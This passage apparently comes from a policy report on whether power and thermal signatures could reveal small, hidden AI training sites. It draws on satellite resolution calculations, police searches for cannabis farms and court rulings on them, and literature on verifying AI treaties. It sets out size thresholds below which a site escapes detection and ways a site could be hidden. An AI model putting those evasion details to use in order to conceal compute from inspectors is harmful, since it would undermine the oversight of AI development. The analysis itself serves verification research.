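(area of the object ÷ area of the pixel) × temperature difference.

Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters wide and cover 10,000 square meters. A condenser of 10 square meters that is 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings raises the pixel's temperature by 10 ÷ 10,000 × 15 = 0.015 degrees. A pixel 3.5 meters wide covers 12.25 square meters, and the same condenser would raise it by 12 degrees if it lay entirely inside. If it lay across the corner of four pixels, each would warm by about 3 degrees. (Strictly, the camera averages radiation rather than temperature, but at these temperatures the difference is less than a tenth.)

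The next table extends the calculation to larger sites, assuming that each 100 kilowatts of heat needs 10 square meters of condenser and, for the three coarser instruments, that all the equipment fits into one pixel. ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, MODIS is a NASA instrument that observes the whole Earth daily, and SatVu is a British company that sells thermal images.

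| Source of the image | Pixel width | 100 kW site | 1 MW site | 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, on a refined grid | 500 m | 0.0006° | 0.006° | 0.06° |
| Landsat | 100 m | 0.015° | 0.15° | 1.5° |
| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | 0.03° | 0.3° | 3° |
| SatVu | 3.5 m | up to 12° | 15° in about 8 pixels | 15° in about 80 pixels |

The noise in Landsat's current thermal sensors is about 0.05 degrees, more than three times the signal of the 100-kilowatt site. ECOSTRESS has smaller pixels but more noise, about 0.1 degrees. Both instruments could in principle measure the 1-megawatt site if nothing else in the pixel varied. With 3.5-meter pixels, noise hardly matters, because a 12-degree rise would be easy to see even with an error of 2 degrees.

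### Sunlit roofs, clouds and nighttime images

Surface temperatures vary across the landscape by much more than the sensor noise. On a summer afternoon, a dark roof can be 30 degrees warmer than the grass around it. If the roof covers 2,000 square meters, it raises the temperature of a Landsat pixel by 6 degrees, 400 times as much as the condenser does. A pale roof, a wet parking lot or the shadow of a taller building can change the pixel's temperature by several degrees in either direction.

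If an observer could allow for most of this and needed a rise of only one degree, a site would need about 7 megawatts of air-cooled equipment within a single Landsat pixel to produce it, under the table's assumptions. This is close to the size at which Clymer's classifier succeeded, but the two figures are unrelated. The thermal estimate would change with the temperature of the coils and the layout of the equipment.

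A running condenser should stand out most clearly from the roof beneath it late on a cold night, when there is no direct sunlight and concrete and asphalt, which stay warm for hours after sunset, have had time to cool. Landsat takes most of its images by day, and the Detroit image was taken at about 12:15 p.m. ECOSTRESS passes over a given place at different hours, including at night, but its pixels are too wide for a small site. High-resolution thermal images taken at night are the most useful, and mainly commercial companies and governments can supply them.

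Timing also limits the number of images. *HeatMat* gives Landsat's interval as 16 days, so one satellite would pass over a site five or six times during a 90-day run. If clouds hid half of those passes, about three usable images would remain, and a second Landsat satellite would double that number. Thermal infrared doesn't penetrate thick cloud, so a thermal camera above the clouds can't provide the oversight "regardless of weather" that SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises.

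### Reported warming around data centers

One widely reported study claims that satellites have measured a strong warming effect even with very wide pixels. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, combined MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 with a database of more than 11,000 data centers. They kept the 8,472 locations outside dense urban areas, removed seasonal variation and outliers, and were left with 6,733 data points. For each one they calculated

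Δ = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) ÷ k,

where T₀ is the average surface temperature in the month when the data center began operating and the other terms are the temperatures in the k months before. With k set to 60, or five years, the average rise was 2.07 degrees, and individual rises ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 degrees. The paper reports an average rise of 1 degree as far as 4.5 kilometers away and some effect up to 10 kilometers, an area where 343 million people live.

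This warming may not come from waste heat. The formula compares each place only with its own past, and Marinoni and colleagues describe no comparison with other buildings that went up in the same years. A new warehouse without computers also replaces fields with concrete and roofing, which warm up in the sun. If waste heat did cause the warming, satellites might find fairly small data centers in old, free images.

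Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, makes this objection on behalf of Uptime Institute, a data-center industry body with an interest in the question, writing that roofs and parking lots alone could account for the rise. According to Judge, the paper's "AI hyperscalers" are mostly facilities of about 10 to 20 megawatts that predate the AI boom, and operators bring them up to full power gradually. The writer Masley reaches a similar conclusion and calculates that exhaust heat could explain at most 3% of the reported warming. Futurism's *Hot Commodity* notes that Masley's analysis relied partly on feeding the paper to the AI model Claude.

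A simple calculation supports the critics. Twenty megawatts spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers comes to 0.3 watts per square meter. Keeping the ground one degree warmer takes at least 6 watts per square meter to balance the extra infrared it emits. The waste heat could therefore warm the circle by no more than about 0.05 degrees, even if wind carried none of it away.

Wind also keeps the warming small close to the building. If a light wind of 3 meters per second mixes 20 megawatts of heat into the lowest 100 meters of air, the air crossing a 500-meter pixel warms by about 0.1 degrees. The warm surfaces of the cooling equipment add about another 0.1 degrees to the pixel's average. Together, the two effects account for about a tenth of the reported 2.07 degrees.

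The paper's regional examples are even harder to explain by waste heat. The paper suggests that data centers may help explain an unusual warming of about 2 degrees in Aragón, a Spanish region of nearly 48,000 square kilometers. At the same 6 watts per square meter per degree, warming the whole region that much would take more than 500 gigawatts, over ten times the average power that Pilz and Heim estimate all the world's data centers draw.

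Two features of the results raise doubts about the data. Monthly temperatures commonly vary by a degree or more with the weather, so some of the thousands of places should have been cooler in the opening month than in the five years before, yet the smallest reported change is a rise of 0.3 degrees. Filtering may have removed the cooler cases, which would push up the average. The temperature also jumps in the month when operations begin. Warming from sunlight on the roofs should have started earlier, when they were built, and waste heat should rise gradually because the servers usually arrive over a longer period.

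Comparing data centers with warehouses of the same size and age in the same areas would settle much of this, but it would still measure only surface temperature. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) argues that such measurements are a poor guide to the heat that endangers people in cities.

### Thermal images of known sites

Other thermal work has started with a data center whose location was public. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported team that applies satellite data to health and air quality, examined the QTS Atlanta 1 data center with Landsat 8 to explore whether the satellite can assess data-center temperatures. This single example can show what a large data center looks like in such an image, but not how often the method would distinguish a data center from other buildings.

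Most accounts of finer images come from vendors. DataCentreNews UK relays SatVu's statement that its technology can record activity day and night with 3.5-meter pixels, and that a planned group of satellites could revisit a place up to 20 times a day. SatVu has also photographed the heat from a cryptocurrency mine in Texas (*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*). The largest mines draw hundreds of megawatts, thousands of times as much as a 100-kilowatt site.

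A drone can fly much closer. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, another vendor's account, describes a thermal drone flight on March 9, 2026, over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. One 50-megawatt unit there was due to start up in October 2025. Ordinary pictures showed cooling units across its roof, but thermal pictures showed that they were uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the 50-megawatt unit was not yet operating. That conclusion is sensible, because 50 megawatts of heat would have to leave the building somewhere. It is less certain that the thermal pictures would reveal a few racks under test, because their heat might pass through only one or two of the many cooling units.

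Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center starts operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment. In both cases, the observer already knew the building's address and purpose. The camera only had to show whether the equipment was running, which an ordinary photograph can't do.

### Searching a country or checking an address

The cost of images may not prevent a search. The Federation of American Scientists reports prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing the contiguous United States once would cost about $115 million. Photographing only its urban areas, roughly 3% of the land, would cost about $3.5 million but would miss some sites.

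People could look at every candidate building. According to the building survey, there are 188,000 commercial buildings in the same band of average power draw as a 180-kilowatt site. At five minutes each, examining them all would take about 15,700 hours, or eight people working full-time for a year. The observer would first need the utilities' records to identify the buildings. Even then, most of the buildings with cooling equipment could not be ruled in or out, because the equipment of a small training site looks like that of other buildings.

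Repeated thermal images at night could shorten the list. If an ordinary building's cooling units are warm on three nights out of ten, and the nights are independent, the chance of finding them warm on five nights in a row is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, which would leave about 460 of the 188,000 buildings. But the nights are not independent, since a hot week keeps many air conditioners running. More importantly, cold stores, telephone exchanges and ordinary data centers give off heat every night, so taking more images would not remove them from the list. The images provide roughly the same information as a utility's load factor, but with more gaps and no measurement of power.

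Satellites and aerial cameras are more useful when the observer lacks the utility's records, such as when the building is in another country. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can use satellites without the other state's consent, but aircraft need access to its airspace. They recommend using satellites as a first filter for sites of about 10 megawatts and above, then confirming each lead with other evidence.

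For a 100-kilowatt site, it is better to get the address first, from a chip sale, an informant or an unusual electricity record, and then use the camera to test a specific suspicion. Police have used thermal cameras on suspected cannabis farms in much the same way. If a company says that a warehouse is empty, a condenser that stays warm on several winter nights contradicts that claim, though it doesn't show that the building contains computers or that they are training a model. A cold condenser is weaker evidence, because the training run may have ended or paused, or the heat may leave by another route.

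### What governments may be able to see

Governments have better cameras than the public record shows. In August 2019, President Trump published a picture of an Iranian launch site that outside analysts attributed to a US reconnaissance satellite. They estimated its resolution at about 10 centimeters, finer than any commercial satellite image of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may detect smaller data centers than open research can, and that the smallest size they can detect depends on how well the agencies combine their methods.

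Diffraction limits the smallest detail a telescope can resolve to about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers and an altitude of 300 kilometers, a mirror 2.4 meters wide, the size of the Hubble Space Telescope's, could resolve details about 1.5 meters across. A thermal image that sharp would distinguish a small condenser from the roof around it and might show which of several units were running. Shorter infrared wavelengths would give finer detail, as would imaging from aircraft, which could fly much closer.

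Even a perfect picture of a cooling unit from a secret camera wouldn't show whether the heat came from processors or from freezers. An agency may gain more from matching images with intercepted messages, purchase records and informants' reports than from having a better camera. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts is also for a site whose owner makes no effort to hide it. They judge that even sites of 10 to 100 megawatts could escape detection if their owners tried to hide them.

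## How police found indoor cannabis farms by power and heat

Cannabis grown indoors needs strong lamps, so police in North America and Britain have spent decades looking for small rooms that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. No other search for buildings of this kind has left such a long public record. Power and heat readings helped most when officers already suspected an address. When police in Sacramento, California, used them to pick suspects from a whole city's customers, their suspects included households that grew none, and police in England who were searching for cannabis found a room full of computers instead.

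### Lamps and servers

Growers traditionally hang a 1,000-watt lamp over every few plants. Almost all of the lamp's electricity ends up as heat, so the room also needs fans, air conditioning and often a dehumidifier. The energy analyst Evan Mills estimated in 2012 that a growing space for four plants, about 1.2 meters square, uses 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year in total. That averages 1.5 kilowatts, the same as the allowance made earlier in this report for one H100 chip with its cooling.

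A farm in a house may have from a few lamps to several dozen. In a lawsuit over Sacramento's power records, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, compiled the lists of addresses that police had received. One list has the note "16+ lights", according to EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025). Growers commonly leave the lamps on for 18 hours a day over young plants and 12 hours over mature ones, according to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025). The table compares 16 such lamps, without their cooling, with AI hardware.

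| Load | Power when on | Hours a day | Energy in 30 days | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 lamps over mature plants | 16 kW | 12 | 5,760 kWh | 50% |
| 16 lamps over young plants | 16 kW | 18 | 8,640 kWh | 75% |
| One server with eight H100s, cooled | 12 kW | 24 | 8,640 kWh | close to 100% |
| A 100-kilowatt training site | 100 kW | 24 | 72,000 kWh | close to 100% |

A household that averages 1.25 kilowatts uses 900 kilowatt-hours in the same time, so either the lamps or the server would stand out on a home electricity bill. Hourly readings, unlike the total alone, would distinguish the server from the lamps over young plants, because the lamps go off at the same time every day and the server keeps running. A 100-kilowatt site uses as much electricity as 8 to 12 farms of this size, but it would probably be in a commercial building, where bills that large are common.

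### From a tip to a recorder on the line

In the best-known court cases, officers had a reason to suspect a house before they looked at its electricity use. The simplest check was to compare the house's use with that of similar houses. In *R. v. Plant* (1993), police received an anonymous tip about a house in Calgary, and an officer looked up its electricity use on a computer terminal linked to the city's utility. Over six months, the house had used four times as much electricity as comparable properties. The Supreme Court of Canada held that police needed no warrant for these records, because total electricity use revealed little about how the occupants lived.

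If the comparable houses averaged 1.25 kilowatts, a house that used four times as much averaged an extra 3.75 kilowatts. Seven or eight 1,000-watt lamps running for half the day would account for the difference, but so would electric heating on a street where everyone else burns gas. The comparison allows for the local weather and the size of the house, but not for what the occupants own, so the tip mattered as much as the electricity figure.

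Police in a later Calgary case, *R. v. Gomboc*, also measured when a house used power. In January 2004 they noticed condensation and stains on Daniel Gomboc's windows and curtains, and no snow on his roof, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Foiled Again*. ABlawg (2011), a law blog, adds that drug officers smelled growing cannabis, watched the house and questioned the neighbors. They then asked Enmax, the power company, to install a digital recording ammeter, which logs the current flowing to a house over time.

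A roof bare of snow was a crude measure of the heat escaping through it. Ten centimeters of fresh snow on a 100-square-meter roof weighs about a tonne. If the snow is already at its melting point, melting it takes about 330 megajoules, or 19 hours of heat leaking through the roof at 5 kilowatts. Poor insulation can also clear a roof, and a site that blows its waste heat out through a condenser might leave the snow in place.

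The recorder stayed on the line for five days, long enough to show whether a cycle repeated. Lamps on a timer draw high power during the same hours each day. DWW's *Supreme Court of Canada considers privacy of utility customer data* explains that police were looking for the 12- or 18-hour pattern and did not get a warrant for the recorder. The graph matched a growing operation, and police used it, along with the smell and appearance of the house, to get a search warrant.

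The Alberta Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored the conviction by 7 to 2 in November 2010. Blue Line's *Supreme Court restores guilty verdict in Calgary grow op case* (2010) calls the court badly split. Four of the seven judges in the majority thought that the recorder revealed too little about life in the home to need a warrant. The other three relied on an Alberta regulation that let customers ask the utility to keep their information confidential, which Gomboc had not done. York University's *R v Gomboc* (2011) also discusses this regulation. The blog post *Supreme Court considers privacy in electricity consumption* (2010) notes that the case was also unusual because the utility was itself a victim of illegal electricity use.

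### Power that never reaches the meter

Many growers avoid large bills by running a cable around the meter. A list of high-usage customers is useless against them, because their meters record little. The utility can still find the missing power if it also measures the supply to the local transformer:

unexplained power = transformer supply − sum of the customers' readings − expected losses.

Suppose a transformer serves ten houses that together average 12.5 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts each. Sixteen 1-kilowatt lamps that run for half the day average 8 kilowatts. If a grower steals all of that power, the transformer supplies 64% more than the meters record, far above the few percent normally lost in the wires. A recorder placed on the suspected line outside the house then identifies the address, because the stolen current has to pass through that line.

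This test distinguishes thieves from paying customers much more clearly than the monthly total distinguishes farms from large houses. A training site that pays its bill shows no gap between the two measurements, however much power it draws. Utilities also have a financial reason to look for theft, but little reason to investigate a paying customer who earns them money.

### Thermal cameras and the courts

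Police also looked for heat. In 1991, William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, began to suspect that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his home, part of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, Elliott and a colleague scanned the building with a thermal imager from a public street (Scalia, 2001). According to the summary in the US Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), Kyllo's garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of his home and substantially warmer than the neighbors' units.

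Conditions were nearly ideal for the camera, since it was a winter night and the agents stood close enough to distinguish individual patches of wall. Even so, they combined the scan with informants' tips and utility bills, and the judge considered all three before issuing the search warrant. The agents found more than 100 plants.

The Supreme Court ruled, 5 to 4, that the scan was a search and needed its own warrant. Under the majority's test, the government conducts a search when it learns details of a home that it could otherwise learn only by entering, and does so with a device that is not in general public use. The dissenting justices thought the agents had merely observed heat on the outside of the walls. The majority replied that every detail of a home is private, so the scan was a search even if it revealed nothing intimate.

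Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *R. v. Tessling* (2004). Police acting on informants' tips had flown over an Ontario house with a thermal camera. The judges held unanimously that this was not a search under Canada's constitution, partly because the image showed only that some surfaces were warm, not what was heating them.

*Kyllo* protects homes, and Scalia's opinion distinguishes it from *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), in which the court allowed the government to photograph an industrial complex from the air without a warrant. An American agency that wanted to scan a warehouse for computers would therefore have a stronger legal argument than Elliott did. Its thermal image would be harder to interpret, though, because warehouses rarely share a wall with two similar buildings used for the same purpose.

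### Inspections in British Columbia

In 2006, British Columbia passed a law that let municipalities request a list of all homes with unusually high electricity use, instead of starting from one address and comparing it with its neighbors. The threshold was 93 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 3.9 kilowatts and was about three times the average for a home in the province. Surrey and other municipalities sent inspectors, often with police officers, to check the listed homes for dangerous wiring.

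The province justified the inspections by the risk of fire, so a town didn't need evidence of a crime to inspect a house. An inspector inside could also tell within minutes whether cannabis was growing there, which no one could determine from outside readings. But many houses without cannabis exceeded the limit of 93 kilowatt-hours a day. A large home with electric heating can do so in cold weather, and a hot tub or heated pool adds to the total.

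In Surrey, Jason Arkinstall and Jennifer Green were willing to let in the electrical inspectors but not the police, and the city had their power cut off. The province's Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the law violated Canada's constitution by letting inspectors enter homes without a warrant. In the town of Mission, homeowners faced inspection fees of about $5,200, and residents went to court over the program. A town could easily apply the limit to every home, but the visits that followed were slow, disputed and expensive for people who had done nothing wrong.

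### Sacramento's lists

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) supplies electricity to about 650,000 customers. Around 2014, according to the City of Sacramento, a police captain found a way to request lists of the utility's heaviest residential users. The city was responding to violent crime and unsafe buildings connected with illegal farms. From 2017, it also fined residents $500 for each plant they grew at home above a limit of six, according to CapRadio, the local public radio station. In more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019, CapRadio found that police had relied on the lists to launch investigations.

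According to EFF, the limit fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, or from a steady 9.7 kilowatts to 3.9. The City of Sacramento says police adjusted it because growers had adopted more efficient equipment. The lower limit almost exactly matched British Columbia's figure and was closer to what large ordinary houses use. EFF reports that one of the utility's own analysts admitted to having used 3,500 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. More efficient chips would undermine a fixed power limit for AI sites in the same way.

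From July 2023, about every three months, a police employee asked SMUD for a list of the customers in each zip code who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. The police removed addresses outside the city from the list, and SMUD then searched its hourly records for 12- or 18-hour cycles. SMUD gave police the names, addresses and monthly totals of the customers who passed both tests, but not their hourly readings.

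Customers whose total was between 2,800 and 8,000 kilowatt-hours usually received a letter warning that someone might have used the property to grow cannabis and giving them 30 days to correct any violation. If nobody replied, police asked for newer readings and investigated only if the pattern persisted. If the total was above 8,000 kilowatt-hours, officers usually skipped the letter. They looked at the house from outside, checked public sources such as Google Maps and sought a warrant if they found probable cause.

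The check for the lamps' 12-hour cycle was the best part of this design because it ruled out heat pumps and large families, which don't use power in 12-hour blocks. It would also have ruled out nearly every AI training site, since a server running day and night has no such cycle, even if it uses three times the limit. Growers with two rooms of plants could have avoided detection too, by lighting the rooms at alternate times. The lists were mainly of homes, although EFF records that Sacramento police asked for "houses/warehouses" in 2015 and 2016.

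The lists in those records also changed length too quickly to be a good estimate of the number of farms. In September 2017, SMUD sent 289 addresses above 5,000 kilowatt-hours from three zip codes. In February 2018, it sent 99 for the same zip codes and limit. The end of the air-conditioning season could explain the drop, but the city's new fines could also have driven growers away. By late April, before the summer heat, lists for these zip codes had 208 addresses, though the limit may have been different. Despite the lists' unreliability, SMUD labeled all 222 addresses on a set from June 2016 as "growing," after an officer had asked for the lowest limit that would "almost guarantee a grow."

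According to EFF, SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips over a decade. EFF does not say how many led to a farm, and the tips may include many repeats because police repeatedly requested lists for the same zip codes. The surviving documents may never reliably show what share of the tips led to a farm. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) says SMUD kept few of its communications with law enforcement, so EFF's lawyers had to get them from the city and other local governments.

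At least some of the tips were wrong. EFF represented Alfonso Nguyen, one of the people who sued. It says sheriff's deputies came to the home of one of its clients, an immigrant from Vietnam, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search. He had never grown cannabis, and he used more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. This is his own lawyers' account, but a test based on total electricity use can be expected to produce this kind of error.

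The lists that reached the police depended on human judgment as well as meter readings, and that judgment may have added errors. EFF quotes SMUD analysts who had called one home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian" and another because "multiple Asians" had reported there. In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD denies that it edited lists to leave only Asian-sounding names and argues that the plaintiffs had all but abandoned their claim of discrimination.

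### What the Sacramento court decided

The parties mainly disputed whether searching everyone's records counts as an investigation. California law bars a publicly owned utility from disclosing customers' electricity data, with narrow exceptions. The city argued that its requests were part of an ongoing investigation of illegal farms and that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in a monthly total. SMUD added that its hourly readings were too coarse to reveal customers' private lives and that the law required it to share the data with police who asked.

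In November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang rejected the claim about an ongoing investigation. Police had regularly requested information about whole zip codes without any report or other evidence of a crime at a particular address. In her final judgment on January 8, 2026, the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), Chang ordered SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code unless there is an ongoing investigation.

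The ruling was narrower than the plaintiffs had wanted. Chang denied their claim that the program violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, as well as every claim against the city and its police chief. The city had sent no request since November 2024. In March 2026, EFF asked the court for about $2.1 million in fees and costs, after more than four years of work and nearly 100,000 pages of documents. The judgment comes from a trial court and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it shows how a privacy law can stop a search that is technically easy.

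A federal appeals court had already considered readings four times as frequent as Sacramento's, from Naperville, Illinois, where the city-owned electric utility records each home's consumption every 15 minutes. Kanne (2018), in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, wrote for the court that collecting these data is a search because they can reveal what happens inside a home. He applied the reasoning of *Kyllo*, so the result may last only until such meters come into general public use, according to Reason's *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*.

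The court nevertheless found Naperville's search reasonable without requiring any suspicion of the residents, because the utility collected the readings to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. It warned that its conclusion might change if police had easier access to the data. So a utility may record a 15-minute history for every home, but police would find it harder to justify searching all those histories for suspects. Both the Illinois and the California lawsuits were about homes, and businesses usually have a weaker claim to privacy.

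### A bitcoin mine in Sandwell

In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided a unit on an industrial estate in Sandwell, near Birmingham, England. They had heard that many people visited it at different times of day. A police drone had recorded a strong source of heat in the building, and wiring and ventilation ducts were visible outside. These signs fit a cannabis farm, but the officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The power company discovered that someone had bypassed the meter and stolen thousands of pounds' worth of electricity.

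This is the closest case in the police record to a small training site. A bitcoin machine of that period drew roughly 1.3 to 3.3 kilowatts, so 100 of them would have needed 130 to 330 kilowatts, about as much as 90 to 220 H100s. The drone measured the heat correctly, but the officers mistook its source for a cannabis farm. Stolen electricity is one of the more specific signs of a cannabis farm, but here it was powering bitcoin machines.

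Hourly power readings might have prevented the mistake, because a bitcoin mine runs day and night while grow lamps follow a cycle, but a bypassed meter can't provide them. Even hourly readings would not have shown whether the computers were mining bitcoin or training a model. It is more encouraging for an observer that ordinary police work led to a computing site of a few hundred kilowatts at most, even though nobody was looking for one. However, the visitors had drawn attention to the building, and neither such visitors nor stolen power would be normal at a small training site that pays for its electricity.

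### A paying tenant with a constant load

The houses in these cases stood out mostly because houses normally use little power. Sixteen lamps on a 12-hour cycle average 8 kilowatts by themselves, more than six times an ordinary household's total use. The same lamps would add 30% to the use of an average US office building, which draws 27 kilowatts according to the building survey. A 100-kilowatt training site in a former supermarket would draw less than the average supermarket does, so its bill would look normal in the kind of comparison with neighbors that made Plant's look suspicious.

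The timing of power use would not help find a training site either. Investigators in Calgary and Sacramento knew to look for lights switching on and off on a schedule because cannabis plants need darkness, and few other uses of electricity switch at such exact times. A training site has no such schedule. It draws power steadily, and cold stores and telephone exchanges do so about as steadily. It also lacks the signs an officer can notice without instruments, such as the smell of the plants and moisture on the windows.

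Even the smallest practical training sites in the earlier calculations draw more power than a typical house farm, which makes them easier to detect. At 100 kilowatts or above, the utility may have to install a transformer. A training site also has to keep expensive chips at one address for months, while a farm in a rented house can move after a harvest. These differences would help an observer most if a developer put servers in a home. A single eight-GPU server there would exceed Sacramento's last limit threefold, but a commercial tenant with the same server would never have been on the list.

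Growing cannabis without permission was illegal in all these places, so an officer who saw the plants had evidence of a violation. But AI servers are legal almost everywhere, so unless a law restricts training, police can't get a warrant merely by showing that a building probably contains chips.

Farms were also far more common than hidden training sites are likely to be. SMUD could send police hundreds of addresses from a few zip codes and expect some of them to be farms. If a country had only a hundred training sites, a much smaller share of the addresses on such a list would be real targets. Police could also use the many farms they had already raided to improve their methods, while an observer looking for training sites would have few, if any, confirmed examples to learn what errors to expect.

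### Farms that nobody found

According to the City of Sacramento, its expert in the Sacramento case reported that nearly 97% of the city's investigations of illegal farms originated with SMUD's data. That figure counts only cases that police opened, so it doesn't measure the share of tips that were correct or the share of all farms that the lists included.

An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a city has 1,000 farms, 600 of them in houses with high bills and a clear lamp cycle. The other 400 run on stolen power, use too little to pass the limit, or are in commercial buildings. If police find half of the first group through the lists and 10 farms in the second through neighbors' tips, they find 310 in total. Almost 97% of those cases began with power data, but police missed 69% of all farms and could not have found 400 of the 1,000 through the lists.

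Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent searches. If one finds a farms, the other finds b, and m farms appear in both, the total is roughly

a × b ÷ m.

If police found 300 farms from power lists and 50 from neighbors' reports, with 25 in both groups, the estimate would be 600. In the invented city, that would be correct for the houses with high bills but would miss the other 400, because the formula works only if every farm has some chance of appearing in each search. There is little to compare in Sacramento because nearly all of its investigations came from one source.

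Police reports give a biased picture of the typical indoor cannabis farm. They describe heavy power use, timed lamps and hot roofs partly because officers chose houses by those signs. Well-insulated farms with efficient lamps and paid bills were less likely to appear in the reports, so their share of all farms is unknown. A detector built from the farms that police found would be best at finding similar farms, and the AI training sites hardest to find would resemble the farms missing from its examples.

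## Estimates of the chance that a divided run is found

Police records can't show how likely officers were to find a given cannabis farm, and there are no raids on hidden training sites to count. Researchers who study how states could verify an AI treaty have instead reasoned about how small a site must be to become hard to find. They expect power and heat to reveal large sites but not small ones. However, their best-supported threshold, 10 megawatts, comes from a single test of an image classifier.

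### Detection from 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. They divide this into three tasks: preventing forbidden use of the chips inspectors already monitor, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They sort the policies in eight published proposals under these tasks and ask at what size each policy stops working, which they call its enforcement breaking point.

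The estimates for undeclared chips cover facilities of four sizes and assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table adds each facility's power at 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the figure used in the earlier calculations.

| H100-equivalents | Power in their analysis | Power at 1.5 kW each | Assessment if the owner hides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 150 MW | Satellites detect it reliably |
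| 10,000 | 10 MW | 15 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.5 MW | Much harder, because its cooling and load resemble those of hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 100 kW | 150 kW | No outward sign sets it apart |

Koopmanschap and Barten grade detection in words and don't give probabilities. They conclude that detection worsens sharply below 10,000 H100-equivalents and that finding undeclared chips is the first of the three tasks to become unworkable as facilities shrink. They can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners try to hide them, though they think hiding a site of 100,000 would be difficult.

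According to the paper, the figure of 10,000 depends on one piece of open research, Clymer's classifier. The true boundary could be lower, and the paper gives no lower bound.

The number of chips at the boundary will also rise as chips become more efficient. A 10-megawatt site holds about 6,700 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. The same power supports about 9,300 H100-equivalents in Nvidia's GB200 racks, at about 1.1 kilowatts each. If efficiency keeps improving by 26–40% a year, a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents that draws 10 megawatts today would need 4 to 5 megawatts in three years. A treaty organization that relied on the 10,000 figure would then be looking for sites that draw less power than any the classifier recognized.

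Koopmanschap and Barten discuss two other physical methods more briefly. Sensors for vibration, sound or radio emissions have to be near the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. They think monitoring network traffic also looks weak, because the heavy exchange between chips stays inside the facility. That argument doesn't apply to a divided run, whose sites must send each other updates throughout training. Traffic may therefore be a better clue to a divided run than their paper suggests, although other businesses also move large encrypted files between buildings.

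Their paper also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which some volunteer training projects use, and considers only technical obstacles. The Sacramento case suggests that legal limits may matter before technical ones do.

### Other judgments about power and heat

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each data center has 5,000 chips and needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 US homes use. Scher and Thiergart judge this "likely too small" for power use to help find secret data centers, and they think a national government that already had the chips could hide each cluster.

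The 6-megawatt figure comes from Nvidia's data sheet, but the conclusion about detection is a judgment, and whether it is right depends on who is looking. A 6-megawatt load would take up more than half of a typical 10-megawatt feeder, so the local utility's engineers would study it before connecting it. A foreign intelligence agency that can't see the utility's files would have a much harder time finding it. Scher and Thiergart are writing about the foreign agency. They say that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to deceive the authorities.

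They also point out that hundreds of existing data centers are large enough to house such a cluster. An observer who looked only for unknown buildings would miss a cluster inside a known one. But most data centers mainly do other work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity goes to uses other than AI, so if inspectors visited every large data center, most visits would be wasted.

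Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about detection by heat. They call infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because computing hardware gives off so much heat. They don't estimate the smallest site such images could reveal, and the pixels of public thermal satellites are far too wide to show a small one. They drew their list of ten verification methods from published work and informal interviews, and they don't claim it is complete.

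They suggest measuring the electricity that reaches a data center and converting it into FLOP. They warn that this may be accurate enough to detect only large violations, and list computing spread over several smaller sites among the main weaknesses of remote methods. The conversion is rough even with perfect readings, because one megawatt for 90 days supports about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s but about 4 × 10²⁴ on GB200 racks that train with 8-bit numbers.

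Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. Their study covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They think a treaty needs, among other checks, a way to rule out both hidden data centers and large, decentralized collections of chips, which would include those used in a divided run. They propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The power meters would be inside known data centers and would help inspectors check that the declared computing is consistent. Satellite images would only supplement the six layers and are less robust.

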